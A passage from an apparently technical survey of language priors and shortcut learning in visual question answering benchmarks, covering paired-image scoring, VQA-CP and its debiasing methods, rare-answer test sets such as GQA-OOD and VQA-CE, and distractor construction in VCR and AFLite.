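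They first sorted the questions into groups, such as questions about the colour of apples. Within each group they removed questions with common answers to make the distribution of answers flatter, while keeping the answers in the same order of frequency. The invented figures below show the effect on one group.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 70 | 30 |
| Green | 20 | 20 |
| Yellow | 10 | 10 |
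| Best score without the image | 70% | 50% |

The aim was to weaken the priors while keeping the dataset roughly true to life, where red apples are more common than yellow ones. "Red" therefore remains the best guess without the image. Smoothing also works on groups of questions rather than individual ones, so it does not guarantee that the same question will appear with two similar photographs and different answers. Hudson and Manning's question-only network still scored about 41%, compared with about 54% for their best model with images.

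### Scoring pairs and groups

Even in a perfectly paired dataset, a system that cannot see the images gets half of the yes/no questions right. Scoring by pair removes this credit, because a system that gives the same answer for both images scores zero. Two later tests extended this rule to groups of four.

Each example in *Winoground* (Thrush et al., 2022) has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. For example, one caption describes plants surrounding a light bulb and the other a light bulb surrounding plants. A model rates how well each caption fits each image. It earns the text score if it prefers the right caption for both images, the image score if it prefers the right image for both captions, and the group score if it does both.

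Each item in *NaturalBench* (2024) has two photographs and two questions, each with two possible answers. Each question has a different answer for each photograph, and the two questions have different answers for the same photograph. Models earn credit for answering one question correctly on both photographs, answering both questions correctly about one photograph, or getting all four answers right.

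| Rule | Random guessing | Ignoring the images |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One yes/no question, two images | 1/4 | 0 |
| Winoground text score | 1/4 | 0 |
| Winoground image score | 1/4 | 0 |
| Winoground group score | 1/6 | 0 |
| NaturalBench, one question on both images | 1/4 | 0 |
| NaturalBench, both questions on one image | 1/4 | up to 1/2 |
| NaturalBench, all four answers | 1/16 | 0 |

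The two group scores have different chance levels, although each depends on four model outputs. In NaturalBench, a guesser gives four independent answers, each with a 1/2 chance of being right, so the chance of getting all four right is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. In Winoground, the model rates four image-caption combinations and passes if it rates both correct ones higher than both wrong ones. Four random ratings can fall in 24 orders, and the two correct combinations rank highest in four of them, so the chance of passing is 4/24, or 1/6.

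A model that looks at the photograph but ignores the question also fails on NaturalBench, because it gives the same answer to both questions about each photograph. Models that pick whichever option best fits the photograph fail for the same reason.

Scores under these rules look low partly because the rules are strict. A model that is right 90% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get both answers right in 81% of pairs and all four right in 66% of groups of four. It helps to compare real models' scores with this kind of baseline. In *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) give NaturalBench results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023. It got 67.3% of single answers right, so with randomly scattered errors it would get 45% of question pairs and 21% of full groups. It scored 37.7% and 12.7%.

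The difference arises because the model often gave the same answer to both photographs. Its single-answer accuracy is the share of pairs with both answers right plus half the share with exactly one right, so exactly one was right in

2 × (67.3 − 37.7) = 59.2%

of pairs. When a question has two possible answers and the correct one changes between photographs, getting exactly one right means repeating an answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B therefore failed to distinguish the photographs in about three fifths of pairs, which its 67.3% conceals. The same calculation gives 54% for Cambrian-8B, a stronger model from 2024.

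### Images that contradict common knowledge

Searching for partner photographs failed when the alternative was too rare. Image generators can now create a blue banana or a five-legged dog. Researchers use these generators to make images for testing and training models, and to vary the gender or race of the people shown.

Luo and colleagues built a test called ViLP from 300 questions with three images each. One image shows the answer most people would guess, and the other two show unlikely answers. For instance, a football might be round in one picture and shaped like a ring in another. Each question also comes with a true statement that hints at the usual answer. GPT-4o, given only the text, got 92% of the usual answers right and none of the unlikely ones, which confirms that the unlikely answers require the image.

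With images, people scored 98% on the unlikely answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the 2024 models, scored 70%, and GPT-4o scored 66%. Removing the hints lowered GPT-4o's score to 56%, perhaps because the hints clarify what the question is about, but raised the weaker LLaVA-1.5-13B's score from 35% to 42%.

Some low ViLP scores reflect a failure to follow instructions rather than poor vision. The test accepts only one-word answers, and Cambrian-8B broke this rule 62% of the time. It scored 9%, but would have scored about 48% if its longer correct answers had counted.

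The altered animals in *Vision Language Models are Biased* are part of a larger test that also covers logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. A typical image shows an Adidas-style shoe with four stripes instead of three. Five leading models from early 2025 averaged 17% on the altered images, and 76% of their answers were the ones the researchers had predicted from common knowledge or the surrounding pattern. The optical illusions raise the average, because they have only two possible answers and the models scored about 51% on them. Without the illusions, the average is 11%.

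The same models scored 100% on a small set of unaltered images. This shows that they recognised the subjects, but not that they could count, since a model can answer that a dog has four legs without counting them. A better control used plain rectangles, which have no usual number. The small model LLaVA-OneVision distinguished four rectangles from five 66% of the time, and four-legged animals from five-legged ones 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. It counted poorly even with rectangles, and prior knowledge made its counting worse.

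The researchers also checked whether information about the number of legs had reached the model. A simple classifier that used only the output of LLaVA-OneVision's vision component could tell four legs from five with 95% accuracy, yet the full model answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. This suggests that the model received the evidence and overrode it, although the classifier had thousands of training examples and may have learned to detect traces of the editing.

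Newer models' scores on this test vary widely. The scores below come from ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) and the results published with *Seed2.0*.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Seed1.8: 62.0% | Seed2.0 Pro: 77.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 24.3% | Gemini 3 Pro: 50.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 21.7% | GPT-5.2: 28.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 30.2% | Claude Opus 4.5: 21.4% |

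These figures aren't directly comparable with the 17% average. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16% in the original study and 24% here, so the test conditions probably differed. But the differences between models are far too large to be explained by test conditions. General ability doesn't explain them either, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 match or beat Seed2.0 Pro on many other tests in the same results.

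A high score on altered images alone can also hide a new shortcut. Every altered animal in this test has exactly one extra leg, so a model that learned to add one to the usual number would get them all right without counting. There is no evidence that any model does this. Scoring each altered image together with its normal version would rule it out, because a model that always added one would get every normal image wrong.

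*CounterCount* allows that check because it pairs normal images with ones altered by adding or removing parts. Alzahrani and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 96.9% of normal images and 47.5% of altered ones, so it must have got both right in 44% to 48% of pairs. Two open models did better on the altered images, Gemma-4-31B with 64.6% and Qwen3.8-27B with 62.1%.

The models answered without extended reasoning, so those results may understate what they can do in normal use. But reasoning added only 3.8 points on average for the four open models tested with it, and a warning that some images were altered added 4.3 points across all sixteen models. Models wrongly gave the usual number about 65% of the time when a part had been removed, compared with 22–36% when parts had been added.

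Counting questions may also understate how well models notice the unexpected. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) compares original and edited images in five areas. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 93% on the original images to 15% on the edited ones for counting, but only from 97% to 58% for questions about whether something was present. On industrial images, its accuracy was higher on the edited versions (85%) than on the originals (73%).

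## Test sets where the usual answer is wrong

VQA v2's paired images weakened the language prior, but the usual answers are still the same in training and test, so a model still gains by memorising them. VQA under Changing Priors (VQA-CP) removes that advantage by re-splitting the data so that common training answers are rare in the test set.

### How VQA-CP divides the questions

Agrawal and colleagues made one version of VQA-CP from the 2015 data and another, VQA-CP v2, from VQA v2. They pooled the training and validation questions and divided them in two steps:

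1. They grouped questions that start with the same words and have the same answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go together if both answers are "white", but a question about a black dog goes into a different group.
2. A program assigned each whole group to training or test. After adding a group to the test set, it looked for an unassigned group containing as many as possible of the words that training still lacked, and put that group into training. It stopped when the test set held about a third of the data.

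The search for missing words keeps the test questions to things that also appear in training. In VQA-CP v2, training questions contain 99% of the distinct words in the test questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover about 96% of the test answers. The training and test sets differ in how often each answer goes with each type of question. For "What sport" questions, the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test.

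Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested existing models on VQA v2, then again on VQA-CP v2. The models included SAN (Stacked Attention Networks), an early attention model, and Neural Module Networks, which assembles a different sequence of processing steps for each question.

| Model | Overall, VQA v2 | Overall, VQA-CP v2 | Yes/no, VQA v2 | Yes/no, VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training answer | 32.1% | 8.8% | 64.4% | 19.4% |
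| Question only | 43.0% | 16.0% | 68.0% | 35.1% |
| Neural Module Networks | 51.6% | 27.5% | 73.4% | 38.9% |
| SAN | 52.0% | 25.0% | 68.9% | 38.4% |
| MCB | 59.7% | 36.3% | 77.9% | 41.0% |

On VQA-CP v2's yes/no questions, every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Failing to recognise what is in the images would only lower accuracy to about 50%, so the models must have been favouring answers that were common in training. They may still have used the images, because favouring the usual answer can be sensible when a model can't reliably identify what a photograph shows, and VQA-CP penalises that too. On questions other than yes/no and number questions, MCB kept much of its accuracy, scoring 40.6% compared with 51.8% on VQA v2.

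Agrawal's group also designed a model, GVQA, that separates recognising what is in the image from identifying the kind of answer the question needs. For "What color is the dog?", one part finds the dog and lists what it recognises, such as "black", "dog" and "furry". Another part uses the question to determine that the answer should be a colour. The part that processes the image never receives the opening words "What color is the", so it can't learn which answer usually follows them.

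### Training a model to avoid the prior

Later methods kept an ordinary VQA model and changed its training. They added a question-only branch, a small network that answers without the image, and used it to make the main model rely less on the prior. At test time, the main model answers alone. Much of this work used UpDn (Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention), a model that detects objects in the image and weights them by their relevance to the question.

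Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, set the two networks against each other. The branch tries to predict the answer from the main model's internal encoding of the question. The main model tries to answer correctly while making that encoding useless to the branch, so it minimises

L(main) − λ × L(branch),

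where L is each network's loss and λ controls how hard the main model works against the branch. If λ is too high, the encoding no longer even indicates that "What color" calls for a colour. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards the main model for being more certain with the image than the branch is without it.

With both terms, SAN scored 33.3% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 31.3% for GVQA. A question-only network could answer 24.8% of the training questions correctly from ordinary SAN's encoding but only 13.9% from the new one, so the new encoding revealed less about the answers. UpDn gained much less, from 39.7% to 41.2%.

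Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, used the branch to change how much the model learns from each example. The branch produces a mask m(q), with a value between 0 and 1 for each possible answer. During training, the method multiplies the main model's scores f(v, q) by this mask, answer by answer, and computes the loss from the result:

masked scores = f(v, q) × m(q).

For a question about the colour of a banana, the mask favours "yellow". In their example, when the banana is yellow, the mask raises the probability of the correct answer from 80% to 94%. This cuts the loss from 0.22 to 0.06, so the model learns little from it. When the banana is green, the mask lowers the probability of "green" from 50% to 30%, which raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.20, so the model learns more from the exception.

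RUBi raised the score of Cadene and colleagues' own baseline model from 38.5% to 47.1%. They also tried rebalancing alone, sampling the training data so that all answers to each type of question were equally common. The same model then scored 42.1%, so resampling achieved about two fifths of RUBi's gain.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, had the branch supply the prior so that the main model would not need to learn it. Their branch knows only the type of question, meaning its opening words. In the simplest version, the method multiplies the main model's probabilities p by the branch's probabilities b during training:

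combined probability ∝ p × b.

Suppose "white" is right for 40% of questions starting "What color is the", and the branch already assigns it a probability of 40%. A main model that uses only those opening words does best by giving every answer the same probability, which leaves the branch's estimate unchanged. To do better, it has to use the image or the rest of the question.

This version barely helped on VQA-CP v2, raising UpDn from 39.2% to 39.9%. The learned mixture lets the model decide how far to trust the branch on each example x:

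combined probabilities = softmax(log p + g(x) × log b).

Softmax rescales the results to add up to 1, and g(x) is a learned, non-negative weight. The formula reduces to the simple product when g(x) is 1. When g(x) is 0, the branch has no influence, and the main model can learn the prior itself. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues added an entropy penalty that grows as the branch's contribution becomes more even across answers. The learned mixture scored about 49%, and 52% with the penalty. VQA-CP has no validation set, so they chose the penalty's strength by its results on the test set, which they acknowledged as "an important caveat".

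### Guessing the opposite of the usual answer

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed that a program can do well on much of VQA-CP without looking at the image or reading past the opening words of the question. VQA-CP puts whole groups of questions in either the training set or the test set, so answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test, and vice versa. A program designed to exploit this can give whichever answers were rare in training.

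Suppose that for one type of question, 90% of training answers are "yes" and 10% are "no", and that the test reverses these shares. To invert the training distribution, divide 1 by each share, which gives 1.11 for "yes" and 10 for "no", and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The guesser should now say "yes" 10% of the time and "no" 90% of the time. On the test it will be right

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%

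of the time. The table compares this with other ways of guessing.

| Strategy | In-domain score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 90% | 10% |
| Random answers from the training distribution | 82% | 18% |
| Random answers from the inverted distribution | 18% | 82% |
| Always "no" | 10% | 90% |

The guesser scores 82% on the test without looking at anything, and its 18% in-domain gives it away.

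Teney and colleagues built this guesser for the real dataset, estimating the training distribution separately for each of 65 question types. On the VQA-CP v2 test, it scored 83% on yes/no questions and 49% on number questions, higher than any published method they compared. It scored close to zero on the remaining questions, labelled "other", because they have so many possible answers.

They also tried two deliberately simple changes to a trained UpDn model. One blocked whichever answer the model ranked first, so that it gave its second choice. The other, the random-image regulariser, showed the model each question a second time during training with an unrelated image, and penalised it for giving the correct answer a high probability:

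total loss = ordinary loss + λ × p(correct answer | question, random image).

The table compares these with the published methods, all applied to UpDn, on the VQA-CP v2 test set. Unmodified UpDn scored 38.8% in Teney's own run, slightly below its score in the table.

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, unmodified | 42.3% | 11.9% | 46.1% | 39.7% |
| Adversarial regularisation, both terms | 65.5% | 15.5% | 35.5% | 41.2% |
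| RUBi | 67.1% | 17.5% | 39.6% | 44.2% |
| Learned mixture | 72.8% | 14.6% | 45.6% | 48.8% |
| Learned mixture with entropy penalty | 72.6% | 31.1% | 47.0% | 52.0% |
| Random answers from the inverted distribution | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 31.8% |
| UpDn with its first choice blocked | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 40.6% |
| UpDn with random-image regulariser, λ = 12 | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 55.4% |

The published methods made most of their gains on yes/no and number questions. Adversarial regularisation and RUBi lowered UpDn's score on "other" questions. On a yes/no question, a model that avoids the usual answer has to give the opposite one, which in VQA-CP is usually right. But on a question about colour, avoiding "white" leaves every other colour possible, so the model needs the image to find the right one.

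The random-image regulariser had the best overall score, but almost all of its gain depended on the test set reversing the usual answers. Compared with Teney's own UpDn, it raised the overall score by 16.6 points but the score on "other" questions by only 0.2. On 8,000 questions held out from the training data, where the usual answers had not changed, it lowered accuracy from 64.7% to 54.2%.

Most researchers would have missed that fall, because they usually checked in-domain performance by retraining the model on VQA v2. The pairs in that dataset make "yes" and "no" similarly common, so the method has little to reverse. After retraining on it, Teney's regularised model scored 57.2%, only 2.7 points less than the unmodified one.

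Tuning on the test set made matters worse, because it can favour reversal unintentionally. Adjusting λ or choosing when to stop training can make a model contradict the prior rather than just ignore it. A high yes/no score doesn't prove that a method does this, since unmodified UpDn reaches about 80% on in-domain yes/no questions by ordinary means. But the entropy penalty chosen on the test set has a suspicious side effect. According to figures collected by Teney and colleagues, it lowered the learned mixture's score on VQA v2's yes/no questions from 81.2% to 65.1%.

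### Whether attention maps need to be correct

Other methods, such as HINT and SCR, train UpDn so that its answers depend most on the image regions that people consider relevant. These regions come from maps of where people looked to answer a question, or from people's written explanations of the answer. Both raised UpDn's score on VQA-CP v2 by 8 to 10 points.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with maps that were wrong.

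| Regions the training favoured | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant regions | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random regions, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Wrong maps worked as well as correct ones. With correct maps, accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% for HINT and 75.9% for SCR. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra training helped by making the model forget the usual answers. They then dropped the maps and penalised the model for giving any answer, right or wrong, a high score. Applying this penalty to 1% of the training data brought the test score to 48.9%.

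Correct maps made the models rely somewhat more on relevant regions than wrong maps did, but accuracy was no higher. Even with correct maps, only about 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's depended most on one of the three most relevant regions.

The maps cover only some of the training questions, and the answers in this subset are distributed more like the test set's than those in the full training set are. Teney and colleagues, who include all three researchers behind the map experiment, point out that extra training on the subset might therefore help regardless of what the maps show. In 2020 they knew of no study that had measured this.

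Reich and Schultz (2024) partly defend the approach in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*. These models receive a list of detected objects, and the detector often misses or mislabels the one that matters. If it mistakes a cow for a horse, the model learns from a map pointing to that object that a horse is the evidence for "cow". In their GQA experiments, the input contained all the relevant information for only 30% of training questions.

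Researchers corrected the missing or wrong objects in the training data and tested on questions for which the detector had found everything. With the corrected data, VisFIS, a later method of this kind, improved accuracy under changed priors by 6.3 points, compared with 1.7 points with the uncorrected data. It also raised in-domain accuracy by 2.6 points, which is hard to explain if the method only makes a model forget the prior. Maps that checked what an object was as well as where it was also worked better, by 2.4 points. Few datasets have the detailed object labels these corrections need, so the result shows what correct guidance can do under favourable conditions.

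### Tests that keep the natural training data

Teney and colleagues recommend that researchers who still use VQA-CP test the same trained model both in-domain, on 8,000 questions held out from the training set, and out-of-distribution. Researchers should concentrate on "other" questions, which are harder to game, and can train on those alone. They should tune their baselines as carefully as their own methods and check where any improvement comes from. Because VQA-CP changes only the link between a question's opening words and its answer, Teney and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks include several kinds and degrees of change between training and test data.

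Three later benchmarks keep the training data's natural skew and test models on questions where a shortcut fails. A method can't improve its score on them just by exploiting a deliberate reversal of the answers.

*Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) introduces GQA-OOD, a test set with separate scores for rare and common answers. It takes GQA's existing question groups, such as questions about the colour of roses, and keeps those with unevenly distributed answers. An answer is rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. If 100 questions about roses had the answers "red" (70), "white" (20), "yellow" (6) and "blue" (4), the average would be 25 and the cut-off 30, so every answer except "red" would be rare.

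| Model | Common answers | Rare answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 34.8% | 24.0% |
| UpDn | 49.1% | 42.1% |
| UpDn with RUBi | 40.8% | 35.7% |
| UpDn with learned mixture | 35.9% | 32.2% |
| LXMERT | 57.7% | 49.8% |

RUBi and the learned mixture had helped a lot on VQA-CP, but on GQA they made UpDn worse on both rare and common answers. They narrowed the gap between the two, so they probably weakened the prior, but the models did not learn to find the correct answers. Losses this large may also mean that the methods were poorly suited to GQA's templated questions.

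Rebalancing the training data had a better result. Kervadec and colleagues trained UpDn on GQA's original questions and on the balanced set that Hudson and Manning made by thinning them out, using about the same number of questions each time. Overall accuracy was similar, at 59.8% with the original questions and 60.7% with the balanced ones. Balancing raised accuracy on rare answers from 41.9% to 45.4%, and on the rarest from 18.3% to 24.6%. Balanced training therefore helped most where the usual answer was wrong.

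VQA-CE tests for shortcuts that combine the question with the image. Its creators, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, include Teney and three of the people who developed RUBi. They searched the VQA v2 training data for combinations of question words and detected objects that often go with one answer. They kept a combination if it occurred at least about eight times and predicted the answer at least 30% of the time. One rule is

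"what" + "sport" + a racket in the image → "tennis",

which is right for 98% of the 667 training questions it matches. It fails on "What sport field is in the background?" when someone is holding a racket in front of a soccer field.

The search found about 1.12 million rules, roughly 90% of which combine words and objects. Together, the rules correctly answer 42.3% of VQA v2's validation questions, almost as many as a trained question-only network. Dancette and colleagues collected the 63,298 validation questions for which every matching rule gives a wrong answer. They call these questions counterexamples, and they call questions "easy" if at least one rule gets them right.

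| Model | All questions | Counterexamples | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 63.5% | 33.9% | 76.7% |
| UpDn with RUBi | 61.9% | 32.3% | 75.0% |
| UpDn with learned mixture and entropy penalty | 61.2% | 34.3% | 73.1% |
| UpDn with random-image regulariser | 63.3% | 34.4% | 76.2% |
| ViLBERT | 67.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% |

None of the seven methods tested on UpDn gained more than 0.5 points on the counterexamples. Combining the learned mixture with counterfactual sample synthesis, which had reached 59% on VQA-CP, gained about half a point but lowered overall accuracy by 10 points.

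The large difference in accuracy between easy questions and counterexamples is only a rough measure of shortcut use, because questions that defeat every simple rule are probably harder for other reasons too, such as unusual answers or unclear wording. Comparing methods is more informative, because they are all tested on the same questions.

A few of the rules are about people, including one that predicts "male" when the question contains "what", "gender" and "of" and the image shows a head. It matched only six validation questions and was right for four, but UpDn and ViLBERT both answered "male" to all six. Six questions are too few to show how often either model defaults to "male", but they suggest that such a pattern can involve both the question and the image. A question-only branch would miss a pattern that depends on both.

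VQA-VS extends the idea to nine kinds of shortcut. In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) label each question with its opening words, the keyword and object most closely tied to the answer, and various combinations of these. To find the keyword, they compare how often a word and an answer occur together with how often they would by chance:

log [ n(word, answer) × N / (n(word) × n(answer)) ],

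where n counts the questions containing a word, an answer or both, and N is the total number of questions. If "banana" appears in 1,000 of 100,000 questions and "yellow" is the answer to 2,000, chance would bring them together 20 times. If they actually occur together 600 times, the ratio is 30 and the link is strong.

For each kind of shortcut, Si and colleagues collected rare answers much as GQA-OOD does, producing nine test sets that share one training set. The learned mixture improved UpDn on only a few of them, and methods designed for one shortcut did not improve results across all nine. This is unsurprising for the learned mixture, because its branch receives the question's opening words but no information about other words, such as "banana".

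The new benchmarks differ in the questions they supply for tuning methods. GQA-OOD supplies a separate set of questions with rare answers. VQA-VS supplies only ordinary in-domain questions, because Si and colleagues argue that nobody knows in advance how real data will differ from the training data. The VQA-VS rule is stricter, but it may lead researchers to choose settings that preserve the prior, because the prior still helps on those questions.

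### Evidence in favour of the training methods

Some of the best evidence that a question-only branch can work comes from text. Clark and colleagues added a code to each example in a natural language inference dataset that pointed to the correct answer 80% of the time. They randomized the code in the test set instead of reversing it, so a model could not gain by choosing answers the code didn't point to. A model with ordinary training scored 69.4%, the learned mixture 76.3%, and a model trained with random codes throughout 78.9%. The method recovered about 72% of the accuracy lost to the shortcut.

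That experiment gave the method ideal conditions, because the branch received exactly the feature that caused the problem. In real datasets, researchers have to identify the shortcut first, and a crude branch may miss much of it. Clark and colleagues also mention that the main model learns little from examples the branch already answers well, which in effect shrinks the training set.

Some methods also improved results on "other" questions, where reversing the prior helps little. Teney and colleagues compared several methods trained only on those questions.

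| Method | Change in-domain | Change on VQA-CP v2 test |
|---|---|---|
| Actively seeking | +1.3 points | +3.2 points |
| Gradient supervision | +1.4 points | +1.4 points |
| Unshuffling | −0.8 points | +4.7 points |
| Random-image regulariser, λ = 4 | −2.3 points | +2.0 points |

The first two also improved in-domain accuracy, so they didn't just trade it for out-of-domain accuracy. A method that works can still lose a little in-domain accuracy, because a model that stops using a shortcut should lose some of the points it gained that way. These gains are much smaller than the 12 or 16 points that made changed-prior methods look successful, but they are better evidence that models learned to use the images.

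### Pretrained and current models

Pretraining on large collections of images and text helped more than the methods designed to remove bias. On VQA-CE's counterexamples, the pretrained model ViLBERT scored 5.3 points higher than UpDn, about ten times the largest gain from any of those methods. On GQA-OOD's rare answers, LXMERT, pretrained on about 9 million image-question pairs, scored 7.7 points higher than UpDn. Both models also differ in design from UpDn, so pretraining may not account for the whole improvement.

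Even with pretraining, LXMERT scored 7.9 points lower on questions with rare answers than on questions with common ones. The gap for UpDn was 7.0 points. LXMERT wrongly gave a common answer to a quarter of the questions with rare answers.

Kervadec and colleagues also tested a smaller model that received GQA's correct list of objects instead of recognising them itself. Its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. This suggests that models of that period often gave the usual answer because they could not recognise objects well enough. But LLaVA-OneVision's miscounting of five-legged animals suggests that better recognition may not be enough for newer models.

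VQA-CP is a poor test of current multimodal models. It relies on controlling which answers a model learns in training, but these models have already been trained, possibly on the VQA v2 questions that make up its test set. Researchers can therefore no longer reverse the training prior by dividing a dataset differently. Tests such as ViLP and *CounterCount* instead use images that contradict what a model is likely to have learned, whatever data it was trained on.

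## Adversarial selection by algorithms and by people

VQA v2 and VQA-CP both target a cue that researchers already knew about, which is the usual answer to each type of question. Adversarial selection can work even when no one has identified the cue. A model attempts the questions, and the dataset's creators use its right and wrong answers to decide what to include. They can replace wrong options that the model rejects too easily, discard items whose answers it predicts too reliably, or have people write questions until the model gets one wrong.

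### Distractors taken from other questions

Dataset builders first replaced weak distractors in text tasks. In SWAG (2018), a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. People wrote the correct endings and a machine wrote the wrong ones. SWAG's creators repeatedly trained a model to spot the correct endings and replaced wrong endings that it easily rejected. HellaSwag (2019) used a variant of this procedure. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) warn in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* that, with this approach, a model may learn to tell human writing from machine writing instead of judging what the endings mean.

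Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR) avoids this by using only text that people wrote as correct answers. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *From Recognition to Cognition*, collected about 290,000 questions on 110,000 film stills, such as why one person is pointing at another. A model chooses one of four answers and then one of four reasons for the correct answer. Workers wrote the question, the right answer and the right reason. An algorithm called adversarial matching then supplied the distractors:

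1. A relevance model estimates how likely each answer in the collection is to fit each question. It learned this from questions shown with either their own answer or a random one.
2. A similarity model estimates whether two answers mean the same thing or one implies the other. If so, the borrowed answer might also be correct.
3. A matching algorithm gives every question one answer from another question. It uses each answer once and maximises the total weight of all the matches.
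4. The algorithm runs three times, so each question gets three distractors. In later runs, a new distractor must also differ from those already chosen.

The weight for giving question i the answer to question j is

W(i, j) = log P(answer j fits question i) + λ × log(1 − P(answers i and j are similar)).

The first term favours distractors that sound right, the second penalises those that may be correct, and λ controls the balance between them. Suppose the question is "Why is the man running?" and the correct answer is "He is late for his train." The table gives invented probabilities for three candidates.

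| Candidate | Fits the question | Similar to the right answer | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is hurrying to catch a train. | 0.90 | 0.99 | −0.11 | −0.57 |
| Someone is chasing him. | 0.70 | 0.05 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| The soup is too hot. | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.61 |

When λ is zero, the algorithm ranks the first candidate higher, but that candidate is correct and would make the question unfair. Raising λ to 0.1 makes it rank the second higher, which is plausible but wrong. To set λ, Zellers and colleagues had workers solve 100 questions at each of several values. They chose 0.1 for answers and 0.01 for reasons because people still scored roughly 90% at those values.

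They also matched answers containing "he" only with each other, and did the same for "she". Otherwise a model could have ruled out many options just by identifying the gender of the person in the picture.

Every answer in VCR appears four times, once as the right option and three times as a wrong one, so a model that sees only the options gains nothing from learning which answers are common. Zellers and colleagues checked this by training BERT, a text-only language model, on VCR and on four video datasets in which people had typically written the wrong options too.

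| Dataset | Chance | Options only | Question and options |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieQA | 20% | 33.8% | 35.4% |
| PororoQA | 20% | 43.1% | 47.4% |
| TVQA | 20% | 45.0% | 47.4% |
| TGIF-QA | 20% | 45.8% | 72.5% |
| VCR, answers | 25% | 27.6% | 53.8% |
| VCR, reasons | 25% | 26.3% | 64.1% |

Adversarial matching almost eliminated the shortcut in the options, but it did much less to remove shortcuts that combine the options with the question. BERT chose the right answer more than half of the time without the image, while Zellers and colleagues' own image model scored 63.8%. When choosing reasons, the image model scored 67.2%, only 3.1 points more than BERT. People scored 91% on answers and 93% on reasons, so the images contained much more useful information than the model could use.

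Zellers and colleagues suggest that the similarity penalty contributes to the high blind scores. It makes the four options very different, so one often fits the question noticeably better than the rest. The amount of training data also matters, since BERT's score on answers fell to 39.9% when it trained on 9,848 VCR questions instead of about 213,000.

### People named in both the question and the answer

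Ye and Kovashka (2021), in *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, found that one remaining clue was the overlap in person tags between questions and right answers. VCR uses these tags, such as "person1", to refer to people in the image. One question asks what person1 thinks of person2's dress. The right answer repeats both tags and the word "dress", while one of the wrong options is "She does not approve." The right answer has the most person tags in common with the question in 67.8% of VCR questions, and the figure for reasons is 65.2%.

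Two features of VCR probably produce this pattern. People writing a full-sentence answer tend to repeat the names in the question. Distractors come from other scenes, so a program replaces their tags, partly at random, with people in the new image.

To measure how much models relied on the tags, Ye and Kovashka rewrote the options by rule. They replaced tags in the right answer with pronouns, and replaced pronouns and other people's tags in the wrong options with the tag from the question. For "Where is person2 going?", the right answer changed from "person2 is going into the store" to "He is going into the store". A wrong option changed from "person1 is going to the bathroom" to "person2 is going to the bathroom", and Zellers's model R2C chose this wrong option.

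The table covers the 16,154 questions that mention one person. It gives each model's accuracy with the original options and the number of points it lost after the rewriting.

| Model | Answers, original | Points lost | Reasons, original | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2C | 64.5% | 6.0 | 67.8% | 5.8 |
| HGL | 69.8% | 3.7 | 70.8% | 6.3 |
| TAB-VCR | 70.5% | 5.1 | 72.4% | 6.1 |
| B2T2 | 69.9% | 6.6 | 69.1% | 4.2 |

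On questions about groups, the models lost only about 2 points for answers and 1 for reasons, perhaps because annotators wrote "they" instead of listing everyone. Shared tags therefore account for some, but not most, of the models' accuracy.

The rewriting also created a new shortcut, because it reversed the clue instead of removing it. When Ye and Kovashka added rewritten questions to B2T2's training data, the model scored 78.8% on the rewritten test, well above its usual score on the original questions. As with VQA-CP, a high score on such a test doesn't prove that a model has stopped using shortcuts.

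In a second experiment, they hid the word in each option whose removal most hurt a trained B2T2 model's predictions. R2C's accuracy on answers fell from 63.8% to 49.8%. About a quarter of the hidden words were person tags, and many others were words such as "he" and "is". The drop is weaker evidence of a shortcut, since hiding a word like "not" can change what an option means.

### AFLite

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, discards whole items and needs no new text. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a large set of pronoun puzzles, and Le Bras and colleagues later tested it more widely. It works as follows:

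1. Train a network on a small part of the data and set that part aside. Use the network to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers, called its features.
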